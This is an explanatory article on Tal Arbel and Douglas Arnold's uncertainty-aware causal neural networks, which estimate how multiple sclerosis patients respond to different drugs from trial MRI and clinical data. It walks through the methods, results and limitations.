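# Tal Arbel's uncertainty-aware causal models for predicting treatment effects in multiple sclerosis

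## Why is choosing a treatment for multiple sclerosis a causal question?

Tal Arbel's uncertainty-aware causal models are deep neural networks, programs that learn patterns from many examples. They use a patient's first MRI scan and basic clinical data to predict how multiple sclerosis (MS) will develop on each of several drugs, and they estimate how uncertain each prediction is. Arbel is a professor at McGill University and a core member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. She works with Douglas Arnold, a neurologist at the Montreal Neurological Institute, and with a group of students and colleagues who have published the main papers since 2022. The models learn from the records of completed drug trials, and the group hopes they will one day help doctors and patients choose a suitable drug early.

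### The disease and its measures

MS is an inflammatory disease of the brain and spinal cord. It strips nerve fibres of myelin, their insulating sheath, and in time destroys the fibres too. The most common form is relapsing-remitting MS, in which attacks of new or worse symptoms (relapses) alternate with full or partial recovery. In the progressive forms, disability builds up steadily, either from the start (primary progressive) or after a relapsing phase (secondary progressive). *The role of AI for MRI-analysis in multiple sclerosis* (Falet, Nobile and colleagues, 2025), a review from the Montreal group, describes considerable overlap between these types and a current view that patients lie along a continuous spectrum of inflammation, degeneration and compensation for damage. Current drugs suppress relapses and new lesions well, but slowing the gradual loss of function remains much harder.

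Doctors and trial investigators follow the disease with a few standard measures. Damaged tissue shows up as bright spots on a T2-weighted MRI scan, and an NE-T2 lesion is a spot that is new or has grown since the previous scan. A Gad lesion takes up gadolinium, a contrast agent injected before the scan, and this uptake is a sign of current inflammation. The Expanded Disability Status Scale (EDSS) measures disability in half-point steps from 0 (no disability) to 10 (death). Durso-Finley, Barile and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Probabilistic Temporal Prediction of Continuous Disease Trajectories and Treatment Effects* that the EDSS is noisy.

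Lesions and disability are only loosely connected. New T2 lesions are associated with relapses, so trials use them as a surrogate for outcomes that take longer to appear. But Falet and colleagues report that researchers have yet to find an imaging marker that strongly predicts disability progression. The group's first treatment model predicted lesion counts. In *Personalized Prediction of Future Lesion Activity and Treatment Effect in Multiple Sclerosis*, Durso-Finley, Falet and colleagues (2022) concede that even very effective suppression of new lesions may do little for disability in the long term. A model can therefore predict lesions accurately and still leave open how a treatment will affect disability, which is what most patients want to know.

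### Choosing before anyone knows who will respond

Drugs for relapsing MS can be roughly ranked by efficacy, and the stronger ones may have more severe side effects. Many doctors therefore use escalation, starting with a less effective drug and switching to a stronger one if the disease stays active. Canadian guidelines, which Durso-Finley and colleagues use as their threshold, advise switching to a more effective drug after three or more new or enlarging lesions. Under escalation, patients switch only after new damage appears, and they can permanently lose function before they find an effective drug. Starting everyone on the strongest drug exposes patients who would have done well on a milder one to unnecessary risk.

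Average results do not settle which treatment a patient should take. In the 2022 dataset, the share of patients with fewer than three NE-T2 lesions during the second year was 99.6% on ocrelizumab, 77.4% on interferon beta-1a injected under the skin, 63.8% on interferon beta-1a injected into muscle, and 45.7% on placebo. These treatment groups come from different trials, so the figures are not directly comparable. The ranking is still fairly clear, and a patient who cared only about lesions would take ocrelizumab. But nearly half the placebo patients had fewer than three lesions without any active drug. When a patient on interferon also has fewer than three, the drug may be the reason, or the same might have happened without it.

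### Potential outcomes

In *A Structural Causal Model for MR Images of Multiple Sclerosis*, Reinhold, Carass and Prince (2021) of Johns Hopkins University put the doctor's question simply: "Would this patient respond better to treatment A or treatment B?" They call the question counterfactual because at least one of the two outcomes will not happen.

The Montreal papers handle such questions with the potential-outcomes framework of the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. Each patient has one potential outcome for every available treatment, whether or not they receive it. Write Y(t) for the outcome on drug t and Y(0) for the outcome on a comparator, usually placebo. The individual treatment effect (ITE) is the difference between them:

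ITE = Y(t) − Y(0)

If Y counts new lesions, a negative ITE means that the drug helps.

If a 37-year-old woman in a trial is assigned laquinimod and develops three NE-T2 lesions, three is her factual outcome. Her counterfactual outcome is the number she would have developed on placebo. If that number is seven, the drug spared her four lesions; if it is three, the drug had no effect; and if it is one, the drug harmed her. Her scans are compatible with all three possibilities. Switching her to placebo afterwards would not help much, because she would then be older, with a changed brain and a different disease history. No scan can therefore measure her ITE.

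What a trial can supply is an average over people who resemble her. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the mean effect among patients with the same baseline features x, meaning the scan and clinical data taken before the trial treatment starts:

CATE(x) = E[Y(t) | X = x] − E[Y(0) | X = x]

Here E means the average and the bar means "among patients with". Suppose 200 participants had baseline features like hers, and the half on laquinimod averaged three new lesions while the half on placebo averaged five. The CATE is then −2. This is the best available guess at her own effect, but her effect may differ, because the CATE would be −2 whether the drug prevented two lesions in every such patient or four in half of them and none in the rest. In practice no two brain scans are identical, so a network has to learn which differences between patients matter and pool patients who are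 alike in those respects.

The step from the definition to something computable depends on randomisation. Because chance decided who received laquinimod, the treated and untreated patients with features x do not differ systematically in what would have happened to them on either option. Statisticians write this as independence between the potential outcomes and the assignment W, given X. The average of Y(t) among all patients with features x then equals the average actually recorded among those who took the drug, and likewise for placebo:

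CATE(x) = E[Y | X = x, W = t] − E[Y | X = x, W = 0]

Everything on the right-hand side is in the trial's records. In ordinary clinic data, a comparison between drugs can be biased because doctors tend to give stronger drugs to patients with worse disease. People on ocrelizumab could show more new lesions than people on interferon even if ocrelizumab were better for every patient. An analyst can try to adjust for this, but only by assuming that the records include everything that guided the doctors' choices.

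### Why a forecast is not enough

Choosing a drug requires estimating how much it would change the course of a patient's disease, which a forecast of the disease alone can't show. Suppose two patients would each develop six lesions without treatment, and a given drug would reduce the first patient's count to one and the second's to five. The first patient has a stronger case for taking the drug, even though both have the same forecast without it. In clinical trials, a marker that forecasts the course of disease is called prognostic, and one that forecasts who benefits from a treatment is called predictive. *Enhancing Predictive Imaging Biomarker Discovery Through Treatment Effect Analysis* (2025) stresses this distinction.

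*A data-driven model of disability progression in progressive multiple sclerosis* (2024) sorted patients into subgroups whose disability later diverged, but the subgroups did not separate patients whom treatment helped from those it did not. Forecasting is itself difficult. In *FORESEE-MS*, Akhavan Aghdam, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested five deep learning models on scans from 39 people to see whether a baseline image could show where lesions would later form. None reliably beat a simple atlas of where lesions usually appear. With so few patients, the result is weak evidence about what larger datasets might allow, and the study did not address treatment.

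A causal model has to predict a patient's outcome under each of at least two treatment options and accurately estimate the difference between the outcomes. If that difference is small, errors that would be tolerable in either prediction alone can obscure it.

### The trials behind the models

Most of the evidence comes from the same few trials. Ocrelizumab and rituximab are antibodies against CD20, a marker on certain immune cells. Dimethyl fumarate and laquinimod are taken by mouth.

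| Trial | Form of MS | Drug under study | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRAVO | Relapsing-remitting | Laquinimod | Intramuscular interferon beta-1a, and placebo |
| OPERA I and II | Relapsing-remitting | Ocrelizumab | Subcutaneous interferon beta-1a, no placebo |
| DEFINE | Relapsing-remitting | Dimethyl fumarate | Placebo |
| ORATORIO | Primary progressive | Ocrelizumab | Placebo |
| OLYMPUS | Primary progressive | Rituximab | Placebo |
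| ARPEGGIO | Primary progressive | Laquinimod | Placebo |

Laquinimod was never approved for MS because its average effect in the original phase 3 trials was too small, according to *Estimating individual treatment effect on disability progression in multiple sclerosis* (Falet, Durso-Finley and colleagues, 2022). This makes it an attractive test case, since a drug with a weak average effect may still help some people considerably. But doctors cannot ordinarily prescribe it, even when a model recommends it.

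Randomisation balances patients within a trial but not between trials. It supports comparing laquinimod with placebo in BRAVO, and ocrelizumab with interferon in OPERA. But OPERA had no placebo arm, so to estimate the effect of ocrelizumab against placebo in relapsing disease, the group has to borrow placebo patients from BRAVO and DEFINE. (In the 2022 lesion paper DEFINE contributed only its placebo patients; the dimethyl fumarate arm was added the following year.) Durso-Finley and colleagues justify their CATE formula on the grounds that their data are randomised, and note that the trials had similar recruitment criteria. Even so, patients on ocrelizumab in OPERA I began with about 40% more lesion volume on average than the placebo patients in BRAVO, and with more Gad lesions. The network can adjust for these features because they are among its inputs, but not for differences that nobody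 recorded, so the comparison needs an assumption that randomisation alone does not provide.

### The papers in order

The lesion-count paper came first, in July 2022, at the conference Medical Imaging with Deep Learning (MIDL). It used data from 1,817 patients and covered four drugs and placebo. *Counterfactual Image Synthesis for Discovery of Personalized Predictive Image Markers* (Kumar, Hu and colleagues, 2022), released as a preprint in August 2022, addressed the different problem of how to alter a baseline scan just enough to change the predicted outcome, and so show which features the prediction depends on. Falet and colleagues followed in *Nature Communications* on 26 September 2022. Their model used clinical scores and summary measurements of the scans rather than the images themselves, and it dealt with disability in primary progressive MS. It was meant for predictive enrichment,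 which means enrolling mainly predicted responders in a trial so that a drug's effect is easier to detect.

The treatment models began to estimate uncertainty in 2023, when *Improving Image-Based Precision Medicine with Uncertainty-Aware Causal Models* (Durso-Finley, Falet and colleagues) replaced single predicted lesion counts with probability distributions. It used data from 2,389 patients and was presented at MICCAI, the main conference on medical image computing. The 2024 paper on disease trajectories, also presented at MICCAI, predicted EDSS scores over time instead of lesions at a fixed date. It used data from more than 3,600 patients in six trials, adding ADVANCE, which tested a longer-acting interferon, and ASCEND, which tested natalizumab in secondary progressive disease. Most recently, *Spatio-Temporal Conditional Diffusion Models for Forecasting Future Multiple Sclerosis Lesion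 Masks*, an August 2025 preprint, generated maps of where new lesions would appear on each of six treatments.

Arbel and Arnold co-wrote all the papers from 2022 to 2024. Joshua Durso-Finley, a doctoral student of Arbel's, and Jean-Pierre Falet, of the Montreal Neurological Institute, led much of the work on treatment effects. Nick Pawlowski of Microsoft Research joined in 2023. Drug companies including Biogen, Roche/Genentech and Teva provided the trial data. The data are proprietary, which limits who else can check the results.

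### Where the programme stands

Two grants show what the group plans to do next. Ray (2021), in *MS Society of Canada Grant to Support AI in Predicting Disease Course*, reported a five-year award of CA$1 million to Arnold for a decision tool that would help patients weigh high-efficacy drugs against milder ones with fewer side effects. MS Canada's *AI & MS Discovery Grant* page lists the project as in progress and describes a plan to test the tool on data from McGill's MS clinics, with feedback from patients and doctors. That would be a harder test than any so far, because clinic patients are more varied than trial participants and their treatment is not randomised.

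The second grant went to Arbel, with Arnold as co-investigator. In April 2025 the International Progressive MS Alliance (2025) announced €675,000 over two years for a causal model of disability progression and treatment response. The starting dataset holds about 70,000 MRI scans from 12,000 people, several times more patients than any of the published models used. The announcement describes existing machine learning models for medical images as prognostic tools for untreated patients only, which understates the group's own work since 2022.

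*The new frontier of AI and neurology* (Davidson, 2026), a profile for the research organisation CIFAR, presents Arbel's aim as equitable, safe and trustworthy AI for real clinics. Her team is now building larger models for 3D scans that combine images with clinical history, and she is exploring AI agents that plan and learn from feedback. She told Davidson that, for patients who would otherwise all receive the same drug, such systems have "the potential to match them to their optimal treatment".

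So far the evidence is retrospective. According to Mila's project page, *Improving medical image analysis with AI*, the group tested its model on four randomised clinical trials. These were finished drug trials whose records the researchers reused. None of the papers from 2022 to 2025 reports a prospective test, in which doctors would consult the model before treating new patients, and Davidson's profile of March 2026 doesn't mention one either. The registry site Syfrah lists a prospective trial of another group's software, PRIMUS. It compares consultations that use the software with usual care and records, among other things, how treatment decisions change.

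## Can a first scan predict who will respond to a drug?

The 2022 lesion model can sort patients with relapsing MS into groups that later differ in how many lesions a drug prevents. But it may not be detecting responsiveness itself, because patients with very active disease have more lesions that any effective treatment could prevent. The group's disability paper of the same year tested this explanation and found that a forecast of severity alone accounted for most of the model's ability to predict response.

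### From one scan to five forecasts

The network takes five types of baseline MRI scan from each patient: T1-weighted scans with and without gadolinium, a T2-weighted scan, a proton density scan, and a FLAIR scan, which darkens fluid so that lesions stand out. It also takes masks on which experts marked the T2 and Gad lesions. An encoder condenses the scans and masks into 128 numbers. The encoder is a small ResNet, a standard design built from blocks of filters that detect local patterns, in which each block adds its result to its input. The network then appends the patient's age, sex and EDSS score to these numbers.

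The combined list goes to five separate output networks, or heads, one each for placebo, laquinimod, intramuscular interferon, subcutaneous interferon and ocrelizumab. A trial patient has an outcome on only one treatment, so training corrects only the head for that treatment. Every patient helps to correct the shared encoder. Someone who took laquinimod therefore helps the encoder learn what active disease looks like, which also benefits the placebo head, but only the laquinimod head learns from that person how patients fare on laquinimod. For a new patient all five heads make a forecast, written μ̂, and subtracting the placebo forecast from a drug's forecast gives the estimated CATE:

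τ̂(x) = μ̂_drug(x) − μ̂_placebo(x)

The model forecasts how many NE-T2 lesions appear between one and two years after treatment starts. A few patients develop about 50, and they would dominate the training if it used an ordinary squared error. Durso-Finley and colleagues therefore trained the model on ln(y + 1), the logarithm of the count plus one. If the model forecasts two lesions for a patient who develops 50, that error on raw counts weighs as much as the errors for 2,304 patients who develop three lesions when the model forecasts two. On the log scale, it weighs as much as the errors for about 100 such patients.

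Using the logarithm can make forecasts lower than the average lesion count. If half of a group of similar patients develop no lesions and half develop eight, the average is four, but the best forecast on the log scale converts back to only two. So the difference between two such forecasts is not exactly the CATE, which is a difference between averages.

The researchers also turned each forecast into a yes-or-no prediction of whether the patient would have fewer than three lesions, in line with the Canadian threshold for switching drugs. They still used the lesion counts to estimate treatment effects, because a yes-or-no outcome would not show a fall from twenty lesions to four.

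### Accuracy in each arm

The researchers split the 1,817 patients into quarters and used each quarter once as the test set. For each test, they trained four models on different parts of the remaining data and averaged their forecasts, so no model scored a patient it had trained on. They measured the yes-or-no predictions by average precision. Patients in each arm are ranked from most to least likely to stay under three lesions, and the score is higher when those who did are nearer the top. A random order scores about the same as the arm's base rate, the share of patients who stayed under three.

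| Arm | Patients | Base rate | Clinical model | Full model | Squared log error, guessing the mean | Squared log error, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 362 | 0.457 | 0.72 ± 0.08 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 1.273 | 0.669 |
| Laquinimod | 261 | 0.544 | 0.76 ± 0.02 | 0.79 ± 0.01 | 1.311 | 1.062 |
| Intramuscular interferon | 295 | 0.638 | 0.82 ± 0.06 | 0.87 ± 0.04 | 1.043 | 0.849 |
| Subcutaneous interferon | 431 | 0.774 | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0.913 ± 0.03 | 0.904 | 0.701 |
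| Ocrelizumab | 468 | 0.996 | 0.995 ± 0.01 | 0.996 ± 0.01 | 0.044 | 0.043 |

The model did best on placebo, where it cut the squared error by 47% compared with guessing the mean. On laquinimod and the interferons, it cut the error by about 20%. Its score of 0.996 on ocrelizumab is no better than the base rate. Only about two of the 468 patients on that drug had three or more new lesions, so the model had almost no treatment failures to learn from.

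The weaker results on the drugs also make the estimated treatment effects less accurate. When Durso-Finley and colleagues trained the 2023 version on 2,389 patients, the squared error was 0.84 on placebo, 0.95 on laquinimod, 0.70 on intramuscular interferon and 0.76 on subcutaneous interferon. Two of these errors are lower than in 2022 and two are higher. The comparison is rough because the patients and the training method both changed, but the larger dataset did not consistently improve accuracy.

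### How much do the images add?

On placebo, the full model scored 0.80 and the clinical model 0.72, but each figure varied by about 0.08 across the test folds. The gain on subcutaneous interferon was about 0.01. The clinical model also used two scan measurements that trials already record, T2 lesion volume and the number of Gad lesions. The comparison therefore shows how much a network gains from whole images beyond those measurements.

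Even that comparison mixes two changes, because the full model adds images and also shares one encoder among five heads, while the clinical model was trained separately for each arm. The separate networks that Durso-Finley and colleagues trained on images and clinical data together are a fairer comparison. These scored 0.78 on placebo (0.06 above the clinical model), 0.76 on laquinimod (no change), 0.79 on intramuscular interferon (0.03 below) and 0.916 on subcutaneous interferon (about 0.02 above). Much of the full model's advantage may therefore come from pooling patients across arms. A clinical model with the same shared design would have shown whether it does, but the researchers did not report one.

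In the group's own 2025 review, Falet and colleagues describe the results on forecasting new lesions from baseline scans as promising but preliminary. For disability, they cite a study of 300 patients in which a model using MRI, clinical notes and tabular data reached an AUC of 0.838, against 0.808 without MRI. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who worsens above one who does not.) They add that the dataset may have been too small to train the part of the model that processes images well.

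### Response or severity?

Nobody can check a predicted effect in one patient, so Durso-Finley and colleagues checked it in groups. For each drug, they ranked patients by predicted effect and divided them into thirds. Within each third, they subtracted the average lesion count on placebo from the average on the drug. This difference is called the uplift. If the ranking is informative, the top third should show the largest reduction in lesions.

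It did for all four drugs. The difference between the top and bottom thirds had a p-value below 0.001 for both interferons and ocrelizumab, and 0.0028 for laquinimod. For laquinimod, though, the middle and bottom thirds did not differ significantly (p = 0.89). The model had identified one group in which laquinimod had a larger effect without ranking the other patients, which is still an interesting result for a drug that failed on average.

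Yet a model could pass this test without having learned anything about drug response. If a drug halved everyone's lesion count, it would prevent four lesions in a patient headed for eight but only one in a patient headed for two, so ranking patients by their placebo forecast would produce a large uplift. Ocrelizumab comes close to this case. Almost everyone who takes it develops no new lesions, so its predicted effect is nearly the negative of the placebo forecast. A doctor may still find the ranking useful, because the number of lesions prevented matters to a patient whatever the reason. But the uplift does not show that the scan contains a marker of response separate from severity, and the lesion paper did not compare its ranking with one based on prognosis alone.

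### From effects to a recommendation

A tool that looked only at lesions would recommend ocrelizumab to nearly everyone. Durso-Finley and colleagues therefore add a penalty for risk to each estimated effect:

adjusted CATE = CATE + c × λ

Here c is 0 for placebo, 1 for a low-efficacy drug, 2 for a moderate one and 3 for a high-efficacy one. The doctor and patient choose λ, which is the number of extra lesions they would accept to avoid moving one step up the ladder. The tool recommends the option with the lowest adjusted value. Suppose a patient's estimated effects are −1, −3.5 and −4.5 lesions:

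| Option | CATE | Adjusted, λ = 0.5 | Adjusted, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low efficacy | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Moderate efficacy | −3.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| High efficacy | −4.5 | −3.0 | 0 |

The tool selects the high-efficacy drug at λ = 0.5 and the moderate one at λ = 1.5. The choice changes at λ = 1 because the stronger drug prevents one more lesion than the moderate one but carries one more step of risk. Above λ = 1.75, the tool would recommend no active drug.

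To test the tool, the researchers compared patients who happened to have received the recommended treatment with those who had not, after adding the penalty to everyone's actual lesion count. Patients who had received the recommended treatment did better at every value of λ, and also better than under random assignment. This is an easy test to pass, because when λ is near zero, the recommended group consists largely of people on ocrelizumab, who would do better than the rest even if the tool ignored their scans. The paper does not compare the tool with giving everyone the best single drug at each λ, which would be more informative. The researchers acknowledge that equal steps of risk are a simplification and that a full tool would need to account for side effects, cost and patient preferences.

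### Drugs that never met in a trial

The tool treats all four drug effects alike, but only laquinimod and intramuscular interferon shared a trial with placebo. For ocrelizumab and subcutaneous interferon, the estimates use placebo patients borrowed from other trials, and the borrowing rests on this assumption:

E[Y(0) | X = x, OPERA] = E[Y(0) | X = x, BRAVO or DEFINE]

The method assumes that OPERA patients would have developed as many lesions on placebo as similar placebo patients did in the other trials. Similar means alike in scans, age, sex and EDSS, which are the model's only inputs. They do not include how many relapses patients have had or which drugs they took before. Budil, Rožánek and Petrová (2026), in *Relapse prediction and individualized treatment-effect modeling in relapsing multiple sclerosis*, found both among the most common predictors across 14 studies. If the trials differed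 in these respects, or if their reading centres counted new lesions differently, the model could attribute the difference to the drug.

The 2022 paper's only support for this assumption is the trials' similar recruitment criteria, and the 2023 paper again treats the pooled data as randomised. The closest later discussion is in *Using deep learning for predictive enrichment of clinical trials* (2023), the master's thesis of Falet, a co-author of both papers. He warns that comparing several drugs "can be tricky, particularly when they were tested in different cohorts". He says the cohorts must overlap in their baseline features and the trials must have measured those features in the same way. He notes that overlap is hard to achieve with images because the more detail a model uses, the fewer patients have a close match on the other treatment. Neither condition accounts for unrecorded differences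 between the cohorts.

This matters more for some treatment choices than for others. Ocrelizumab's average advantage over placebo is too large for modest differences between trials to explain. The comparison between ocrelizumab and subcutaneous interferon is also fairly reliable. The tool uses the same placebo forecast to estimate both effects, so the forecast cancels when it compares them, leaving a comparison that OPERA randomised. But a choice between the two interferons, or between laquinimod and ocrelizumab, depends entirely on the assumption.

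Missing patients are a smaller concern that applies even within a trial. The lesion dataset includes 834 people from BRAVO, while the group's disability dataset includes 1,241 from the same trial. Some patients missing from the lesion dataset lacked a baseline image or clinical score, which should not upset the balance between treatment arms. Others missed a later scan, which could upset that balance because patients may drop out for reasons related to how they fare on their treatment.

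### Disability in primary progressive MS

Falet and colleagues applied the same multi-head idea to disability in 2022, using 19 baseline measurements instead of raw images. These included age, disease duration, EDSS, walking speed and hand function. Only T2 lesion volume, Gad lesion count and brain volume came from MRI. They first trained the network on 2,520 patients with relapsing MS, then froze its shared layer and trained new heads on 695 patients with primary progressive MS who had taken placebo or an anti-CD20 antibody (ocrelizumab or rituximab). Each primary progressive trial had its own placebo arm, which largely avoids the problem of comparing across trials.

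The model predicts how fast a patient's EDSS score rises, measured as a slope fitted through about 12 visits on average. For testing, the researchers switched to the standard trial outcome, the time until an EDSS increase that lasts at least 24 weeks. The hazard ratio compares the rate of these increases on the drug with the rate on placebo, and a value below 1 favours the drug. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

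| Test patients | Everyone | Top 50% by predicted response | Top 30% | Other 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either antibody (297) | 0.743 (0.482–1.15) | 0.492 (0.266–0.912) | 0.361 (0.165–0.79) | 0.976 (0.578–1.65) |
| ORATORIO patients only (188 of the 297) | 0.661 (0.383–1.14) | 0.516 (0.241–1.1) | 0.282 (0.105–0.762) | 0.915 (0.471–1.78) |
| Laquinimod, ARPEGGIO (318) | 0.667 (0.369–1.2) | 0.492 (0.219–1.11) | 0.338 (0.131–0.872) | 0.967 (0.447–2.09) |

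The antibodies appear to have cut the rate of progression by almost two-thirds in the 30% of patients the model ranked highest, with little sign of benefit in the rest. But the intervals are wide, implying a p-value of about 0.04 for the difference between the top 30% and the other 70%, and about 0.07 for the difference between the top and bottom halves. The evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one modest test set.

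The laquinimod result is notable because the drug works differently from the antibodies. The relapsing patients in the network's first training stage included BRAVO's laquinimod arm, but a version without that stage ranked the ARPEGGIO patients almost as well. The model may therefore carry over to other drugs, but this test alone cannot establish that, since the same rough calculation gives p ≈ 0.09 for the difference between the top 30% and the rest.

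Results on unseen patients deserve weight because many methods fail on them. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, tested 17 methods on two trials of aspirin after stroke, each with about 20,000 patients. None was consistently reliable, and effects estimated on training patients did not carry over to test patients even within the same trial. Aspirin's average benefit was small, so there may have been little variation in benefit to find. Still, those trials were more than 60 times the size of the antibody test set.

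### A prognostic model comes close

Unlike the lesion study, the disability study included a direct test of whether severity explains the ranking. Falet and colleagues trained a network to forecast progression on placebo only, and ranked patients as if those with the worst outlook would benefit most. They measured the drug's benefit as time free of progression over two years. They scored each ranking by how much this benefit grew as they narrowed the group to predicted responders, so higher scores are better.

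| Ranking method | Antibodies | Laquinimod |
|---|---|---|
| Full treatment-effect model | 0.0565 | 0.0211 |
| Full model without training on relapsing MS | 0.0486 | 0.0190 |
| T2 lesion volume divided by disease duration | 0.0432 | 0.0164 |
| Prognosis on placebo only | 0.0408 | 0.0170 |
| Standard survival regression | 0.0305 | 0.0031 |

The prognostic model reached 72% of the full model's score on the antibodies and 81% on laquinimod. Dividing lesion volume by years since the first symptoms, which a doctor could do on paper, worked about as well as the prognostic model. The full model scored highest on both test sets, but the scores have no confidence intervals, so its lead could be partly due to chance.

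The predicted responders, the top 30% of patients, were younger than the rest, had been ill for less time, and had more disability and larger lesion volumes. They averaged 1.9 Gad lesions, compared with 0.46 for the rest. These are signs of active inflammation, which the drugs suppress. However, patients with a poorer prognosis do not always benefit more from treatment. The subgroups in *A data-driven model of disability progression in progressive multiple sclerosis* differed in prognosis but not in response to treatment. The benefit seems to depend on whether the drug can stop the process that is making a patient worse.

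### Smaller trials through enrichment

Falet and colleagues estimated how much predictive enrichment could reduce the size of a two-year trial of an anti-CD20 antibody. Without selection, where the hazard ratio was 0.74, the trial would need to randomise 1,374 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the drug's effect. For the same chance, it could instead screen 490 people and randomise the 245 with the highest predicted response, using a hazard ratio of 0.49. In November 2022 the Progressive MS Alliance (2022) promoted the model as a way to run shorter phase 2 trials with fewer participants, and announced that drug companies and scientists would have access to it.

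The reduction in trial size holds only if the hazard ratio of 0.49 is about right, and that figure comes from the same 297 test patients. Its confidence interval runs from 0.27 to 0.91. By the same formula, a trial would need fewer than 100 patients if the true ratio were 0.27, and more than 10,000 if it were 0.91. A company planning such a trial would want an estimate from new patients first. Falet and colleagues also suggest randomising a second group, of predicted non-responders, alongside the predicted responders. That would give a rough idea of whether the drug works in them too, and would limit the damage if the model's ranking were wrong.

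Work on individual response in progressive MS is still at an early stage. In *Personalized Treatment Response in Progressive MS*, Bovis, Kappos and colleagues (2025) developed an individual response score from trial data and presented it as a proof of concept. Bovis and the senior author, Maria Pia Sormani, had also worked on the 2022 disability paper. A model trained on anti-inflammatory treatments may not work for drugs that repair myelin or protect nerve cells. For these drugs, Falet and colleagues recommend considering the prognostic model, which does not depend on how any earlier drug worked.

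## What does uncertainty add to a treatment decision?

The 2022 lesion model predicted a single lesion count for each patient on each drug. It could forecast three lesions both for a patient likely to develop two to four and for one who might develop anywhere from none to fifteen. The 2023 model also predicts a range, which can change which drug is better for a patient who especially wants to avoid a bad outcome. The range is a less reliable guide to whether a drug will help a particular patient, because that depends on how the patient's outcomes on two treatments are related, and no trial can observe both outcomes.

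### A mean and a variance for each treatment

The 2023 model keeps the shared encoder and separate heads, with one added for dimethyl fumarate. Each head now outputs two numbers, the mean μ and the variance σ² of a normal distribution for the log lesion count, ln(y + 1). Durso-Finley and colleagues trained the network by maximum likelihood. For a patient whose log count turns out to be z, this amounts to minimising

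ln σ + (z − μ)² / (2σ²)

If the predicted mean misses the outcome by 1, the penalty is 1.31 when σ is 0.5, 0.50 when σ is 1, and 0.82 when σ is 2. The penalty is lowest when σ matches the size of the miss, so both overconfidence and excessive caution raise it. The network is never given a correct value for σ, but it learns to output larger values for the kinds of patients whose outcomes it tends to miss.

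The variance also helps correct a weakness in the 2022 model, whose log-scale forecasts could fall below the average lesion count. If log counts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average count is exp(μ + σ²/2) − 1. In the earlier example of similar patients who develop either no lesions or eight, including the variance raises the estimate from two to about 4.5, much closer to the true average of four.

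Subtracting the placebo distribution from a drug's distribution gives one for the ITE:

ITE ~ N(μ_drug − μ_placebo, σ²_drug + σ²_placebo)

This individual treatment effect is on the log scale, where −0.69 means the drug halves (lesion count + 1). Adding the two variances assumes that a patient's outcomes on the drug and on placebo are independent, given the baseline features.

### Natural variation or ignorance?

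A forecast can be uncertain because patients who look alike at baseline go on to have different outcomes, or because the network was trained on too few similar patients to predict their usual outcome. *Interpretability of Uncertainty* (2024), a study of lesion detection in MS, uses the standard terms "aleatoric" for uncertainty that comes from noise in the data and "epistemic" for uncertainty that comes from scarce training data or from new data that differ from it. More training patients would reduce only the epistemic part.

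The variance in the 2023 model mainly captures natural variation. Durso-Finley and colleagues call their approach Bayesian deep learning, which usually implies some estimate of uncertainty about the network's own weights. But the method they describe fits a mean and a variance by maximum likelihood, which requires no such estimate. A summary of Durso-Finley's doctoral thesis in the conference magazine CVPR Daily describes the probabilistic part as capturing "the natural variance in the disease". An article about the 2023 paper in MICCAI Daily (2023) describes a more ambitious goal of recognising when there are enough data to make a prediction at all. According to the article, researchers often meet patients with characteristics that earlier trials did not include.

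For such a patient, σ could be small and the forecast badly wrong, because training never tested σ on anyone similar. Common ways to detect this include training several networks and measuring how much they disagree, or switching off random parts of one network and repeating the forecast. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues, 2025) describes medical uses of both. Disagreement among the four models that the group averaged in 2022 could have given a rough measure of the uncertainty that σ misses.

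### Testing the uncertainty

Durso-Finley and colleagues tested the model on 2,389 patients, rotating the test set as in 2022. The squared error on the log scale was 0.59 ± 0.03 overall, 0.62 on dimethyl fumarate, and 0.04 on ocrelizumab. The ocrelizumab cases were easy to predict, which brought the overall error below that of every other arm. On placebo the error was 0.84, so a typical forecast missed the lesion count plus one by a factor of about 2.5. If the model forecast three lesions for a placebo patient, a typical miss would mean an outcome of roughly one or nine.

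The researchers then removed the patients with the largest predicted variance, a few at a time, and the error among those who remained fell. The predicted variance therefore indicates which forecasts are more reliable, but this doesn't establish that the model's probabilities are correct. If every σ were half as large as it should be, the patients would be removed in the same order and the error would fall by the same amount, but a stated 95% chance would be too high. The researchers also warn that discarding uncertain predictions is not always appropriate for treatment effects, because it could remove the patients who respond most.

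Errors in the ITE are harder to study because nobody knows the true value. Durso-Finley and colleagues therefore calculated limits on the average squared error. The lower bound is

(average true effect − average predicted effect)²

In a randomised trial, the difference between the arms gives the average true effect. But a model can reach a lower bound of zero on its squared error without distinguishing between patients. Suppose a drug prevents four lesions in half of patients and none in the rest. A model that predicts two prevented lesions for everyone gets the average right, so its lower bound is zero, but its actual squared error is four because it is off by two lesions for every patient.

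The upper bound comes from earlier work by Shalit and colleagues. A simple bound of the same kind follows from the fact that an error in a difference can only come from errors in its two parts:

average squared ITE error ≤ 2 × (squared error on the drug + squared error on placebo)

For laquinimod, this gives 2 × (0.95 + 0.84) = 3.58, a loose limit. Both published bounds fell as the researchers kept only patients with lower ITE uncertainty. The fall in the upper bound adds little new evidence because it largely follows from the smaller errors in each arm. The fall in the lower bound means that predicted and actual effects agreed better on average among patients with more confident predictions. It could also happen if those patients had smaller effects.

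### Turning probabilities into recommendations

As in 2022, the researchers scored each decision rule on the patients who happened to receive the drug it recommended. This time, they averaged those patients' actual outcomes.

One rule recommended laquinimod if the predicted probability of fewer than two new lesions exceeded a threshold. As the threshold rose, a larger share of the selected patients had fewer than two new lesions. Durso-Finley and colleagues take this as evidence that a subgroup can benefit from a drug that failed on average. But many patients with mild disease would also have had fewer than two on placebo, so the result mainly confirms the model's predictions of outcomes on laquinimod.

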